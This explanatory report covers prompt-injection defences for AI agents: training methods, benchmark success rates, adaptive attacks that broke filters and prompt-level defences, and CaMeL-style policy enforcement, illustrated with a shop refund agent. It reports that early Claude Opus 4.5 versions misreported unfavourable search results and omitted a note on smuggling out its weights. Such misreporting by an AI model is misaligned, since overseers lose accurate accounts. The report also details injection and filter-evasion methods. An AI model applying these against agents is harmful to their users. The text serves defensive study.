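Researchers at OpenAI described the instruction hierarchy in 2024, which ranks instructions by source, with the developer's system prompt first, then the user, then text that a tool returns. The training examples include conflicts between these sources. If a ticket tells the refund agent to pay £900 to a new account, the model is trained to respond as it would have without that instruction. The model still has to recognise that a passage is an instruction and that it conflicts with a higher-ranked one, and early versions often failed to do so. Narisetty and colleagues cite tests on GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI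 model from 2024, in which existing attacks succeeded about 68% of the time on one benchmark and 75% on another.

StruQ, short for "structured queries", combines training with a fixed input format. The application puts the instruction and the data in separate sections, divided by reserved markers, and deletes any copies of those markers from the data so an attacker can't forge a boundary. To teach the model to respect the boundary, the developer plants instructions in the data section of many training examples and supplies the correct answer to the real instruction. Training then raises the probability the model gives to that answer.

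He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, applied the same signal to agents. They recorded the actions an agent took when its documents were clean, then trained it to take the same actions when a document contained an injection. The training maximises the sum, over the steps t of the task, of

log P(aₜ | H′ₜ)

where aₜ is the recorded action and H′ₜ is everything the agent has read by that step, including the injection.

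SecAlign uses preference training, which also shows the model what to avoid. Each training input with an injection comes with two answers, one that does what the user asked and one that obeys the attacker. In the refund example, the preferred answer would pay £40 to the customer's card and the rejected one would pay the attacker £900. Training makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. Attackers later broke SecAlign by adapting their attacks to it.

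Reinforcement learning doesn't require answers written in advance. The model attempts a task, software scores the outcome, and training makes the choices that led to high scores more likely. In work by He and colleagues, an agent scored 1 if it finished the user's task without carrying out the attacker's, and 0 otherwise. This discourages needless refusals, but an agent that quits at the first odd sentence gets the same score as one that carries out the attacker's task.

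Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) used a finer scale in *CoER*. An agent scores 1 for finishing safely, −0.2 for failing safely and −1 for carrying out the attacker's goal, even if it also finishes the user's task. Suppose an agent can either stop, which scores −0.2, or continue, which leads to a hijack with probability q and otherwise to a safe finish. The expected score for continuing is 1 − 2q, so continuing scores better than stopping whenever q is below 0.6. A shop would not accept a 60% risk of hijack for an agent that holds its payment key. But the score is only used to guide training, and an agent that learns to continue and ignore the injection scores higher than one that stops or risks a hijack.

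Another model can learn to generate the attacks used in training. Zhang and colleagues trained an attacker and a defender together, and brought back earlier versions of each so that the defender kept training against older attacks. They tested the defender on 1,187 cases in which an attacker could revise its text during the task. The attacker hijacked the original 9-billion-parameter model in 41.3% of cases. Training on fixed attack templates reduced this to 31.0%, and training against the learning attacker reduced it to 25.8%.

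Most of the improvement came in a final stage, in which the defender imitated successful runs by stronger models that had faced the trained attackers. This stage reduced the rate to 0.2%, and the resulting defender finished 76.2% of the tasks safely, compared with 39.6% for the original model. Every defender faced the same attacker model with fixed weights, so the 0.2% doesn't measure how the finished defender would fare against an attacker trained specifically to beat it.

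The large developers use similar methods. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that OpenAI used self-play to train an automated attacker called GPT-Red. GPT-Red tries an injection on a defender, refines it based on the response, and supplies the attacks for later training. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that Anthropic's reinforcement learning includes injections planted in simulated web content.

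### What the training can damage

Training a model to resist prompt injection may make it worse at its ordinary tasks. He et al. measured this on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. Before training, it finished 40% of tasks that had no attack in them. After training to copy recorded actions, it finished only 15% or 16%, depending on which set of attacks was used. Reinforcement learning caused a smaller drop, to 26% or 30%. The copying method also produced lower hijacking rates, but some of that advantage may be spurious, because an agent that can rarely finish its user's task may be no better at finishing an attacker's.

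In two simulated environments, early versions of Claude Opus 4.5 left out something they had found, and Anthropic concluded that its measures against prompt injection were the best explanation. Anthropic describes both cases in the model's system card, a published report on its abilities and safety tests. In one, the model misreported search results that were unfavourable to Anthropic's safety work. In the other, it didn't mention a note, supposedly from an earlier copy of the model, about how to smuggle out its weights.

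This kind of silence would also be a problem in the refund agent. The agent should ignore an instruction planted in a ticket, but the shop would still want to know that somebody had planted it.

### Why the larger set of attacks protected less

An automated attacker can supply thousands of training examples. To test whether more examples make a model more resistant, He et al. ran two published attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the small model Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282.

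The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train one copy of the model on each collection, and tested both copies on 40 AgentDojo tasks with three attacks that neither had seen. One attack used fixed text, and the other two could revise their text over roughly 250 attempts per task. The highest success rate any of the attacks reached was 47.5% against the copy trained on the larger collection and 27.5% against the other.

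Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* gives these rates as 19 and 11 hijacked tasks. It also notes that the researchers had chosen tasks on which simple attacks already worked against the untrained model, so the rates apply to known weak spots rather than ordinary use. The gap of eight tasks isn't conclusive, because chance would produce a gap this large about one time in ten if the two results came from independent samples. The copy with the lower hijacking rate also finished six fewer of 97 clean tasks, so it may have been slightly less capable overall.

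He and colleagues made three other comparisons, using Llama-3.1-8B or the copying method. The larger collection did worse in two and better in one, but each difference was only one or two tasks. The study therefore gives good reason to doubt that more attacks increase protection, but only weak evidence that they reduce it.

He and colleagues attributed the result at least partly to duplication. Once an attack tool finds a trick that works, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already complete, it gets the same reward for repeating the trick on another task as for inventing a new one. Both tools also reward variety, but they measure it by differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers reported that their tool earned this reward by changing letter case or adding irrelevant text. A model trained on a thousand variants of one trick may learn to resist it but remain vulnerable to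 others.

To test this explanation, the researchers used a language model to describe the trick behind each successful attack, then reduced the descriptions to a small set of basic strategies. Another model scored, from 0 to 1, how well those strategies explained attacks from outside the collection. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20. PISmith's stopped rising, or fell, after roughly the first 50 of 250 training steps. Both tools continued to collect attacks, but by this measure the later ones added little to the range of strategies.

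The measure has weaknesses. Help Net Security reports that nobody has checked the second model's judgements against those of people. According to He and colleagues, repeated strategies may also dominate the calculation, which could lower PISmith's score even though its collection only grew. Duplication alone would explain why extra attacks add nothing. For them to do harm, the repeated attacks would also have to crowd out rarer ones, so that the model practised less against the tricks it would later face.

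The researchers' own system, also called PIPETTE, gives the attack tool extra reward when a successful attack uses a strategy its collection doesn't cover. It also trains the defending agent to check, before each action, whether the action serves the user's request. After training, fixed attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average against the two small models. Attackers that revised their text succeeded on at most 10% of the 40 difficult tasks on the three models tested this way. The trained Qwen3-4B finished 64.95% of clean tasks, up from 61.86% before training.

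PIPETTE's advantage over a filter was clearest when the agent had to use a document that contained an attack. PromptGuard, a filter that discards any document it flags, blocked slightly more of one type of attack than PIPETTE did. But discarding documents also removed information the agent needed, so it finished only 16% of its users' tasks during those attacks, compared with 58% for the agent trained with PIPETTE.

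### The figures for Claude Opus 4.5

In Agent Red Teaming, a tool-use benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attackers' success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after a hundred. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* correctly attributes the figures to this benchmark. Narisetty and colleagues confuse it with another test, describing the figures as results from coding environments obtained with Shade, Gray Swan's adaptive attack tool.

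According to the system card, the attack success rate in the coding test with Shade was 0.3% after one attempt and 10.0% after 200 when Opus 4.5 used extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons at length before it acts. Without extended thinking, the rates were 0.7% and 17.5%.

The Agent Red Teaming attacks came from a competition in which thousands of people attacked leading models. Gray Swan selected the ones that worked on several models, so they are much stronger than most of the text Google found on the open web. An attack can also succeed without causing an unintended operation, by making the model reveal a secret or write prohibited content. Gray Swan reports indirect injections separately and also publishes a combined score that includes direct injections and jailbreaks. The 4.7% therefore does not measure the chance that a poisoned ticket will produce a refund.

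In a third test, Shade attacked Opus 4.5 while the model operated a computer through its screen. With extended thinking, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts. Without it, the attack success rate after 200 attempts was 28.6%, or 14.3% with Anthropic's additional safeguards. Every 200-attempt rate in the test is a multiple of one-fourteenth, which suggests there were only 14 scenarios. One scenario would then change the rate by about seven percentage points, which may explain why the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared to do worse with safeguards (92.9%) than without them (85.7%).

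Some published failure rates reflect the safeguards around a model as much as its training. In Anthropic's test of its browser extension, attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against Opus 4.5 alone and 1.4% with improved safeguards. A developer who uses the model through its API without those safeguards should plan for a rate closer to 8.0%.

### What happens over many attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes k attempts fails every time with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

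1 − (1 − p)^k

The table compares this formula with the published rates for Opus 4.5.

| Test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Rate if independent | Published rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Red Teaming | 4.7% | 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| Agent Red Teaming | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63.0% |
| Coding, extended thinking | 0.3% | 200 | 45.2% | 10.0% |
| Coding, no extended thinking | 0.7% | 200 | 75.5% | 17.5% |

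The published rates are all lower than the formula predicts, and most are far lower. Each target combines a particular task with a particular goal for the attacker, and one likely reason for the gap is that some targets are harder than others. The 4.7% is an average over all of them. After a few attempts, the attacker has succeeded against most of the easy targets, and further attempts against the hard ones usually fail.

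Suppose that attacks never succeed against 37% of the Agent Red Teaming targets, and that each attempt on the other 63% succeeds 7.5% of the time. The average success rate for a single attempt is then 0.63 × 7.5%, or 4.7%. The share of targets breached is 34% after ten attempts on each and 63% after a hundred. All three results are very close to the published figures. Other patterns of difficulty could also fit those figures, and the real targets are unlikely to divide so neatly, but the calculation shows that differences between targets could account for the whole shortfall.

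Dependence between attempts could produce the same effect. A model that resists a trick will probably resist the same trick in different words, so an attacker who rephrases a failed attack may gain very little. An attacker who learns from each failure should do better than the formula predicts, yet Shade did much worse in the coding test. The averages alone can't separate the two explanations, but results for each target would help.

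The shop has only one refund agent, so an average over many targets may be a poor guide to its risk. The shop can't tell from the 63% which group in the example its agent belongs to. In the weaker group, an attacker would have a 54% chance of success within ten tickets and would almost certainly succeed within a hundred. In the stronger group, these attacks would never work, although a new kind of attack might.

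### Newer models

Gray Swan has since built a benchmark specifically for indirect prompt injection (IPI). TechFeed reports that it covers 28 scenarios with 1,130 attacks, and that Anthropic and the British and American governments' AI testing bodies helped develop it. The benchmark replaced Agent Red Teaming because Claude models had nearly reached the best possible score. The Opus 4.5 figures therefore can't be compared directly with those for later models.

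On the new benchmark, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 0.2% of single attempts and 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives 15-attempt rates of 5.5% for Opus 4.8, 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures date from July 2026 and don't cover Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released later.

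In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a rate of 8.5% for Astra within 15 attempts, also on attacks from Gray Swan. This rate can't be compared directly with the 2.0% for Opus 5. OpenAI's test, which used 1,810 attacks, gave GPT-5.6 Sol a rate of 27.0%, compared with 20.0% in the earlier results, so the attacks or the test conditions must have differed enough to affect the rates.

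Both sets include GPT-5.6 Sol, which allows a rough comparison between Opus 5 and Astra. Opus 5's rate was about a tenth of Sol's in one test, and Astra's was about a third of Sol's in the other. This suggests that Opus 5 is more resistant than Astra to these kinds of attack, but the ratio between two models can change with the choice of attacks. A reliable comparison would test both models with the same attacks, number of attempts and safeguards.

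OpenAI also tested Astra with GPT-Red. Astra failed to resist 0.21% of indirect attacks, down from 3.77% for Sol, and 0.01% of direct attacks. These tests favour Astra, because OpenAI had used the GPT-Red approach to train it. For its fixed set of jailbreak tests, OpenAI generated half the prompts with an attacker that it had kept out of training, which gives better evidence that resistance extends to unfamiliar attacks. For injection, the Gray Swan result comes closer to such evidence, and Astra still failed 8.5% of the time within 15 attempts.

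Results from tests with the same name may not show a trend. VentureBeat reported no successes in 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding environment. It also reported that 7.03% of single attempts succeeded against the later Opus 4.8 in coding with extended thinking, or 2.09% with safeguards. The newer model may be less resistant to attacks during coding tasks, but the attacker may also have become stronger. Anthropic says Shade, the attacking system, continually improves at finding weaknesses, so a rate from one system card isn't a fixed baseline for the next.

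Failure rates can depend more on the setting than on the model. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in the coding test, but when it operated a computer through a graphical interface, its failure rate was 17.8% for a single attempt and 78.6% within 200 attempts. An operator who checked only the coding rate before letting the model use a graphical interface would badly underestimate the risk.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attackers had no success against Opus 5's browser agents in 129 scenarios. Earlier models did much worse, but a test with no successful attacks can only put an upper limit on the failure rate.

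### What a lower failure rate is worth

In December 2025, OpenAI said that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Narisetty and colleagues argue that if a defence's chance of failure keeps rising as the attacker tries again, the defence reduces the number of incidents but doesn't limit how many can occur. PYMNTS describes a 1% success rate for an adaptive attacker as a meaningful risk.

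Even if prompt injection can't be fully solved, a lower success rate prevents harm when attackers can't keep trying against the same target. An attacker who plants an instruction on a public web page may get only one chance with each agent that visits. If 100,000 agents read the page and the rates from OpenAI's GPT-Red tests applied, successful attacks would fall from 3,770 to 210. The real numbers would differ, since most injections are weaker than GPT-Red's and, as TechRepublic notes, OpenAI's percentages aren't probabilities of a breach in actual use.

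Lower rates also mean that an attacker has to make more attempts. If attempts are independent, one success would take about 27 tries on average at the older rate and about 476 at the newer one. A shop is far more likely to notice 476 strange tickets than 27, and could close the account that filed them. This benefit disappears if the attacker can practise elsewhere, as Lahav did with his own Copilot account, and file only the ticket that works. Schneier on Security holds that nobody can prevent prompt injection in general, but that models are getting better at blocking particular attacks.

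The value of a lower rate also depends on how much damage one successful attack can do. At a failure rate of 0.21%, the shop might tolerate an occasional fraudulent refund if it limited each payment to £100, but it could not accept the occasional loss of its whole customer table. The number of attempts may also grow. Between Sol and Astra, the failure rate in OpenAI's indirect tests fell by a factor of about 18, so if agents came to read 20 times as many hostile documents, slightly more attacks would succeed than before.

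## What happened when attackers adapted to published defences

Many of the failure rates that Anthropic and OpenAI publish come from attackers that revise their attempts. Researchers who proposed new defences usually relied on static testing, which is easier to pass. They ran a fixed set of injections, often older than the defence, against the defended system and counted how many worked. Adaptive testing lets the attacker revise the injections, as a real attacker can. Several defences that blocked almost everything in static tests blocked very little in adaptive ones.

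### AgentDojo

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the simulated office suite, Slack messaging service, travel agency and bank that much of the evidence comes from. The agent receives a user task, such as paying a bill stored in a file, and tools that read and change the simulated records. There are 97 user tasks, some of which take as many as 18 tool calls, and 27 attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. Pairing each user task with each attacker goal in the same setting gives 629 security cases.

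AgentDojo places each injection where an outsider could plausibly write, such as the body of an email, and the agent comes across it while working. When the agent finishes, ordinary code checks the simulated records, for example to see whether the bank made a payment the attacker wanted. An agent that pays the attacker and then warns its user, as Manus warned its owner, still fails. Some earlier test beds used a language model as the judge, but Debenedetti and colleagues avoided this because an injection that misleads the agent might also mislead the judge.

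In early experiments, a fixed injection that addressed GPT-4o and its user by the correct names succeeded 47.7% of the time. The rate fell to about 23% when either name was wrong. A tester who made that mistake could credit a defence with halving the success rate when the wrong name had caused the drop.

Debenedetti and colleagues wrote that AgentDojo was not meant to be a static benchmark, and they made it easy to add new attacks. But many researchers tested their defences only against the attacks that came with it.

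### How prompt-level defences and filters work

Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching are prompt-level defences. In spotlighting, the software puts special markers around each tool result, and the system prompt tells the model never to follow instructions between them. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after each tool result, before the model chooses its next action. Some defences of this kind helped agents complete more ordinary tasks in the 2024 tests, presumably because they emphasised what the user wanted, but Debenedetti and colleagues predicted that sandwiching would not withstand adaptive attacks.

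PIGuard is a small language model trained to tell injections from harmless text. In one common arrangement, software splits each tool result into sentences, PIGuard scores each sentence, and the software deletes those PIGuard flags before the agent reads the rest. PIGuard can miss an injection that doesn't resemble its training examples, and it can flag a sentence that the agent needs. DataFilter is a language model that reads the user's request along with the tool result and returns a cleaned copy of the result. Having the request should help it identify text that is out of place.

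### Twelve defences against stronger attackers

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked twelve published defences, most of which had originally been reported to stop nearly all attacks. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Two of the defences were against jailbreaks and ten were against prompt injection. The team tested eight of those ten in agents, using 80 cases from AgentDojo.

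Static attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and sandwiching, but the adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. The adaptive attack also got past Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor more than 90% of the time each, and past PIGuard, another filter, 71% of the time.

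The eighth defence, MELON, runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a request to summarise the tool results. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, MELON attributes the call to the tool results and flags an injection. This assumes that an injection has the same effect whichever request the model receives. Without any knowledge of MELON, the attacker found injections whose effect depended on the request and succeeded in 76% of cases. With full knowledge of MELON's design, it succeeded in 95%.

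The adaptive attack on these eight defences searched for injections that worked. A language model proposed a new injection, the software tried it on the defended agent, and a second model scored from 1 to 10 how far the agent had gone towards the attacker's goal. The software kept varied, promising attempts and prompted the first model to improve on some of them. When the defence was a filter, the attacker also received the filter's verdict and confidence score. The attack did not use the agent model's weights.

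The other four defences faced attackers with different access. Nasr and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model to attack them, and gave it the methods section of the paper proposing each defence. The model had 32 sessions for each case, with five tries per session. Its score generally depended on the probability that the target model gave to the attacker's desired text, which many commercial services don't reveal. Only one defence, designed to stop jailbreaks, faced an attack that used gradients, which are calculations from a model's weights that show which changes to the input would make a desired output more likely.

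The team also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls and learn whether each attempt had worked, but nobody told them which defence, if any, was present. They beat every challenge. In a selected set of scenarios that both the participants and the automated search tried, the search succeeded in 69% and the participants in 100%.

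A scenario counted as beaten if anyone beat it, so the 100% doesn't show what a typical attacker would achieve. But a company with a public chatbot or inbox is also exposed to its most skilled attacker. The result also suggests that keeping a defence secret gives little protection when attackers can watch the agent work.

The search could make many attempts at each case, so these figures don't show the chance that a single hostile email will succeed. Nasr and colleagues put no tight limit on computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all. They also chose the attack they expected to work best against each defence, and the tests differed, so the percentages can't be used to rank the defences. They still see some value in filters, which are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attacks. Most of the injections that Google found on the open web were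 unsophisticated.

Automated attackers can exploit a bad scoring rule as easily as a bad defence. In one test, the attacking model learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase many times, because language models tend to echo repeated text. This trick didn't test the defence, so the team checked the successful attacks by hand.

### AutoDojo

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, asked how well the defences would work against an attacker with less information. They describe the attackers in *The Attacker Moves Second* as having full knowledge of the defence and access to the model's weights. This overstates the attackers' access in the AgentDojo tests, although the search there had access to the agent's responses and the filters' scores. AutoDojo's attacker doesn't know which defence is present and learns only how often an injection succeeds. An outsider could often learn this too,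 for example by counting the diverted payments that arrive in their own account.

AutoDojo works as follows:

1. It tries several existing injections and ranks them by the number of user tasks in which each one achieves the attacker's goal.
2. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reads the ranking and guesses why some injections did better than others and what kind of defence may be active.
3. The same model writes a new injection, usually by revising or combining earlier ones.
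4. AutoDojo runs the defended agent on the user tasks that involve reading the planted text, counts the successes and adds the new injection to the ranking.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has completed six rounds, then returns the best of the new injections.

Each round can therefore involve many runs of the agent. The attacker also has to find one text that works for different requests, because someone who plants an instruction in a hotel review doesn't know what the next user will ask.

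Ma and colleagues tested ten defences with five main models on 389 cases from AgentDojo's bank, Slack and travel settings. They left out the office suite because in more than half of its cases agents completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's. The table gives the results for GPT-4o-mini, an older model that is fairly easy to mislead. The utility figures come from 57 user tasks run without an attack.

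| Defence | Type | Utility | Static attack success | AutoDojo attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| Reminder before each tool result | Prompt-level | 68.4% | 39.3% | 40.4% |
| Spotlighting | Prompt-level | 59.6% | 51.7% | 46.8% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 63.2% | 54.2% | 49.4% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | Filter | 47.4% | 7.2% | 15.4% |
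| DataFilter | Filter | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| Progent | System-level | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| DRIFT | System-level | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| ROPE | System-level | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |
| CaMeL | System-level | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

PIGuard stopped every static attack on this model and the other four, but AutoDojo succeeded in an average of 28.0% of cases, ranging from 8.6% in the travel setting to 56.3% in the banking setting. In one banking case, the user asked the agent to pay a bill in which the attacker had planted text to redirect the payment. PIGuard deleted most of the static injection. The revised text contained no sentence that PIGuard recognised as an instruction, so it reached the agent intact. The agent paid the attacker and reported that it had settled the bill.

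PIGuard deleted ordinary content along with injections, so the agent completed only 25 of the 57 user tasks with it, compared with 38 without it. DataFilter reduced the number of completed tasks by only one, but AutoDojo raised the attack success rate against it from 12.6% to 33.4%.

In several rows, AutoDojo did worse than the static attack, even with no defence. The researchers required it to return a new injection, so it couldn't reuse an old one that worked better. A real attacker could use whichever worked best, so the attacker's success rate is at least 8.2% against Progent and at least 6.4% against ROPE.

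It is less obvious why PIGuard's failure rate was 71% in one study and 28.0% in the other. Letting AutoDojo see PIGuard's scores and the reason for each failure lowered the attack's success rate to 23.4%. Ma and colleagues found that AutoDojo had concentrated on getting past the filter and had written text that was less effective at directing the agent. More rounds helped only slightly, raising the success rate from 26.0% after two rounds to 30.8% after twelve. The two studies used different agent models and tasks, and Nasr and colleagues may have been able to tailor each injection to a single user request. When AutoDojo received separate feedback for each request, its success rate in the travel setting rose from 8.6% to 15.7%.

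Ma and colleagues ran each test only once, so small differences in their results may be due to chance. The gap between 0.0% and 28.0%, about 109 cases, is too large to be due to chance.

### Rules outside the model

The four system-level defences held up better. Progent checks tool calls against rules derived from the user's request, and CaMeL and ROPE restrict where the values in a call may come from. DRIFT also plans the permitted calls in advance, but it uses a language model to judge whether instructions conflict with the user's task. That model reads text an attacker can influence, which may be why AutoDojo more than doubled the attack success rate against DRIFT on all five models. The rates stayed low, peaking at 9.0%.

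CaMeL blocked every attack on GPT-4o-mini, and at most 1.8% of attacks succeeded on any model. But GPT-4o-mini completed only 15 user tasks with CaMeL, compared with 38 without it. Progent reduced the number of completed tasks by only two, and ROPE by four.

Those losses in utility depend heavily on the tasks. On AgentDyn, a second test bed with more open-ended tasks, GPT-4o-mini's utility fell from 46.7% to 6.7% with Progent, and static attacks still succeeded 15.2% of the time. ROPE kept utility at 43.3% and limited AutoDojo's success rate to 2.9%. Four of ROPE's five developers also worked on AutoDojo, so an independent test of ROPE would be useful. However, the same group had also helped to develop PIGuard and DRIFT, and it published the attacks on those too.

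AutoDojo may also understate the risk to Progent and DRIFT. To save money, the researchers let the attacker practise against versions that used a cheaper helper model, then tested the final injections on versions that used GPT-4o. An attacker who practised on the GPT-4o versions might do better.

In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues criticised the evidence for system-level defences for coming mostly from static tests. They tested an adaptive attack on Progent, using Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, as the agent. It targeted the part of Progent that uses a language model to update its rules. The average attack success rate was 25.8% without Progent, 4.2% with it, and 2.6% for the adaptive attack. They suspect that making the request look harmless to Progent also made it less persuasive to the agent. The agent completed 45.2% of user tasks under attack without Progent and 27.1% with it.

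This adds little to the case for Progent because it was one handwritten attack on one weak model, by a company that builds its own security tools on the same principle. A stronger attacker might achieve its goal using only tool calls that the rules permit, which Narisetty and colleagues name as the next thing to test.

### Tasks that leave the decision to outside text

Ma and colleagues sorted the user tasks by how much the user lets the text that the agent reads determine what it does. In a fully specified task, the request contains the action and all its details, such as a new postal address for the user's bank account. In a parameter-open task, the user names the action but leaves some details to other text, such as the sum on a bill that the agent has to pay. In an action-open task, the user doesn't name the action, as when one user asks the agent to do everything on a to-do list at a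 web address.

With no defence, the static attack on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 43.3% of fully specified cases, 63.9% of parameter-open cases and 87.5% of action-open cases. PIGuard reduced all three rates to zero. AutoDojo then raised them to 17.3%, 31.1% and 54.2%.

An agent changing an address doesn't need to follow instructions in anything it reads, so a defence can treat any instruction in a tool result as suspicious. But an agent working through a to-do list has to follow the instructions in the list, and an attacker's entry can look just like the user's own. The agent couldn't do this job if a prompt-level defence made the model ignore every instruction in a tool result, or if a filter removed them all, because the list is made up of instructions.

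The rates for action-open tasks come from only four user tasks and 24 cases, so the 54.2% is 13 successful attacks. AgentDyn has twelve action-open tasks. Its software-development and shopping tasks followed the same pattern, but its everyday-assistant tasks did not, because the agent went through similar steps there whatever the user had asked. With no defence, the attack on everyday-assistant tasks succeeded in more than 66% of cases of every type.

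On the three models that Ma and colleagues discuss most fully, Progent, DRIFT and ROPE kept the attack success rate to 11% or less for every type of task. But with DeepSeek-v4-Flash, AutoDojo got past Progent in five of the 24 action-open cases (20.8%). When the user asks the system to do whatever is on a list, Progent and DRIFT often permit only tools that read data, because the request mentions nothing else. This blocks a payment added by an attacker, but presumably also any payment that the user had put on the list.

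The refund agent's task is also action-open, because the employee asks it to deal with the next ticket. If the employee instead asked it to refund the kettle in that ticket to the card used to buy it, a defence could enforce that specific instruction. But the employee would have to read the ticket first, which is much of the work the agent was supposed to save.

### Crediting the defence or the model

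The static attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 in 0.3% of cases, or one in 389, with no defence. Any defence tested on that model with that attack was therefore almost certain to look effective. With ProtectAI, however, the rate was 2.8%, higher than with no defence. AutoDojo raised the undefended model's rate only to 1.8%, so the model itself was fairly resistant, at least to this attacker.

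A tester therefore needs the attack success rate for the same model without the defence. If that rate is already close to zero, the test can't show whether the defence stops attacks. It might still show whether the defence makes the model less useful. DRIFT, for example, reduced Haiku's utility from 70.2% to 45.6%.

A low success rate can also mean the attacker was poorly matched to the model. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, compared two automated attacks on 80 pairs of tasks in AgentDojo. On the small open model Qwen3-4B, a search that used only the agent's responses succeeded 45.2% of the time, compared with 24.1% for one that used gradients. Injections developed on small models did not transfer to GPT-5. When the response-only search attacked GPT-5 directly, it succeeded about 5% of the time.

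They also report at least one success in four attempts for 30% of the GPT-5 cases. That figure and the 5% success rate can't describe the same attempts, because four attempts at a 5% success rate can produce at least one success in at most 20% of cases. Either way, anyone who tested GPT-5 only with injections taken from a smaller model would have underestimated the risk.

Hofer and colleagues found that more capable models wrote more effective injections, but that models with safety training sometimes refused to write them. A company that uses such a model to test its agent may get a reassuring result only because the model refused.

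### The output filter that held

In April 2026, Deep, Emmons and colleagues tested a different kind of filter in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*. They put three secrets, including an authentication token, into a chatbot's system prompt. An automated attacker then sent the chatbot ten messages per round for up to 500 rounds, revising its approach based on the replies. Both the attacker and the chatbot ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro with its built-in safety filters off.

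The attacker eventually extracted all three secrets from each of the five defences that relied on instructions in the prompt or on screening the attacker's messages. The first defence failed in round 39 and the last, a version of sandwiching, in round 277. In an initial test of 25 rounds, the attacker had not extracted all three secrets from any of them. The defences tended to fail suddenly, after a long period in which the attacker had extracted almost nothing, so a short adaptive test could have been nearly as misleading as a static one.

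Only the configurations with an output filter leaked nothing. This filter was ordinary application code that blocked any reply containing text from the system prompt. It only compared strings, so no wording in an attack could create an exception. Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 attacks over six runs. Six runs of 5,000 attacks would total 30,000, so 15,000 may be the number for each of the two configurations they tested this way.

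The scoring made a perfect result more likely because the researchers' software checked for leaks the same way the filter did, by searching each reply for the exact secret. Both could have missed a secret that the chatbot revealed in an altered form. The result shows that the filter reliably blocked exact copies, which is useful, but not that it prevented leaks in other forms.

Deep and colleagues also state that every defence that relied on the model eventually broke, but their own results include a partial exception. When they combined all the defences except the output filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks extracted something. The highest score was 0.10, and a single complete secret would have scored at least 0.30. These attacks extracted the chatbot's name or fragments of the prompt, but none of the secrets. Most of the authors work for Swept AI, which sells security testing, and the paper recommends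 the company's product.

The study tested direct injection against a chatbot with no tools, so it didn't measure unintended operations on a backend. On the refund agent, an output filter would check only the final summary, and that check might come too late, like Manus's warning. The chatbot's filter also had the exact text to block, whereas the shop can't know the attacker's account number in advance.

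## CaMeL and other rules enforced outside the model

The system-level defences that did well against AutoDojo leave the decision about each tool call to ordinary software, because their designers expect hostile text to mislead a model sometimes. They therefore do not depend on recognising an injection. One of the strictest is CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning). Edoardo Debenedetti, who also led the work on AgentDojo, described it with colleagues in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It builds on Willison's 2023 "dual LLM" pattern, which gives the tools to one model and the untrusted text to another.

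### One refund through CaMeL

Suppose the employee asks the refund agent to refund the damaged item in the next ticket, using whatever account the customer gives. The next ticket is the attacker's. It names a stranger's order, a sum of £900 and the attacker's own account. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which proposes an extension of CaMeL, describes the system's parts. On this request they would work as follows:

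1. A planning model reads the employee's request and the descriptions of the tools, but not the ticket. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the ticket, asks another model for the order number and the account, looks up the order, and refunds the order's price to that account.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, starts to run the program. It fetches the ticket and tags the text with its source and with the people who may read it.
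3. The interpreter passes the ticket to a quarantined model, which has no tools and can only answer the program's questions. The planted passage misleads this model, so it answers with the stranger's order number and the attacker's account. The interpreter stores both answers and tags them as coming from the ticket.
4. The interpreter looks up the order and takes the price from the order database. The program has no use for the £900 in the ticket.
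5. The program requests the refund. Before passing the call on, the interpreter runs the shop's policy, a Python function that receives the call, its arguments and their tags, and returns either "allow" or "deny". The shop's policy requires the account to come from the employee's request or the order database. This account came from the ticket, so the function returns "deny" and the payment service never receives the call.

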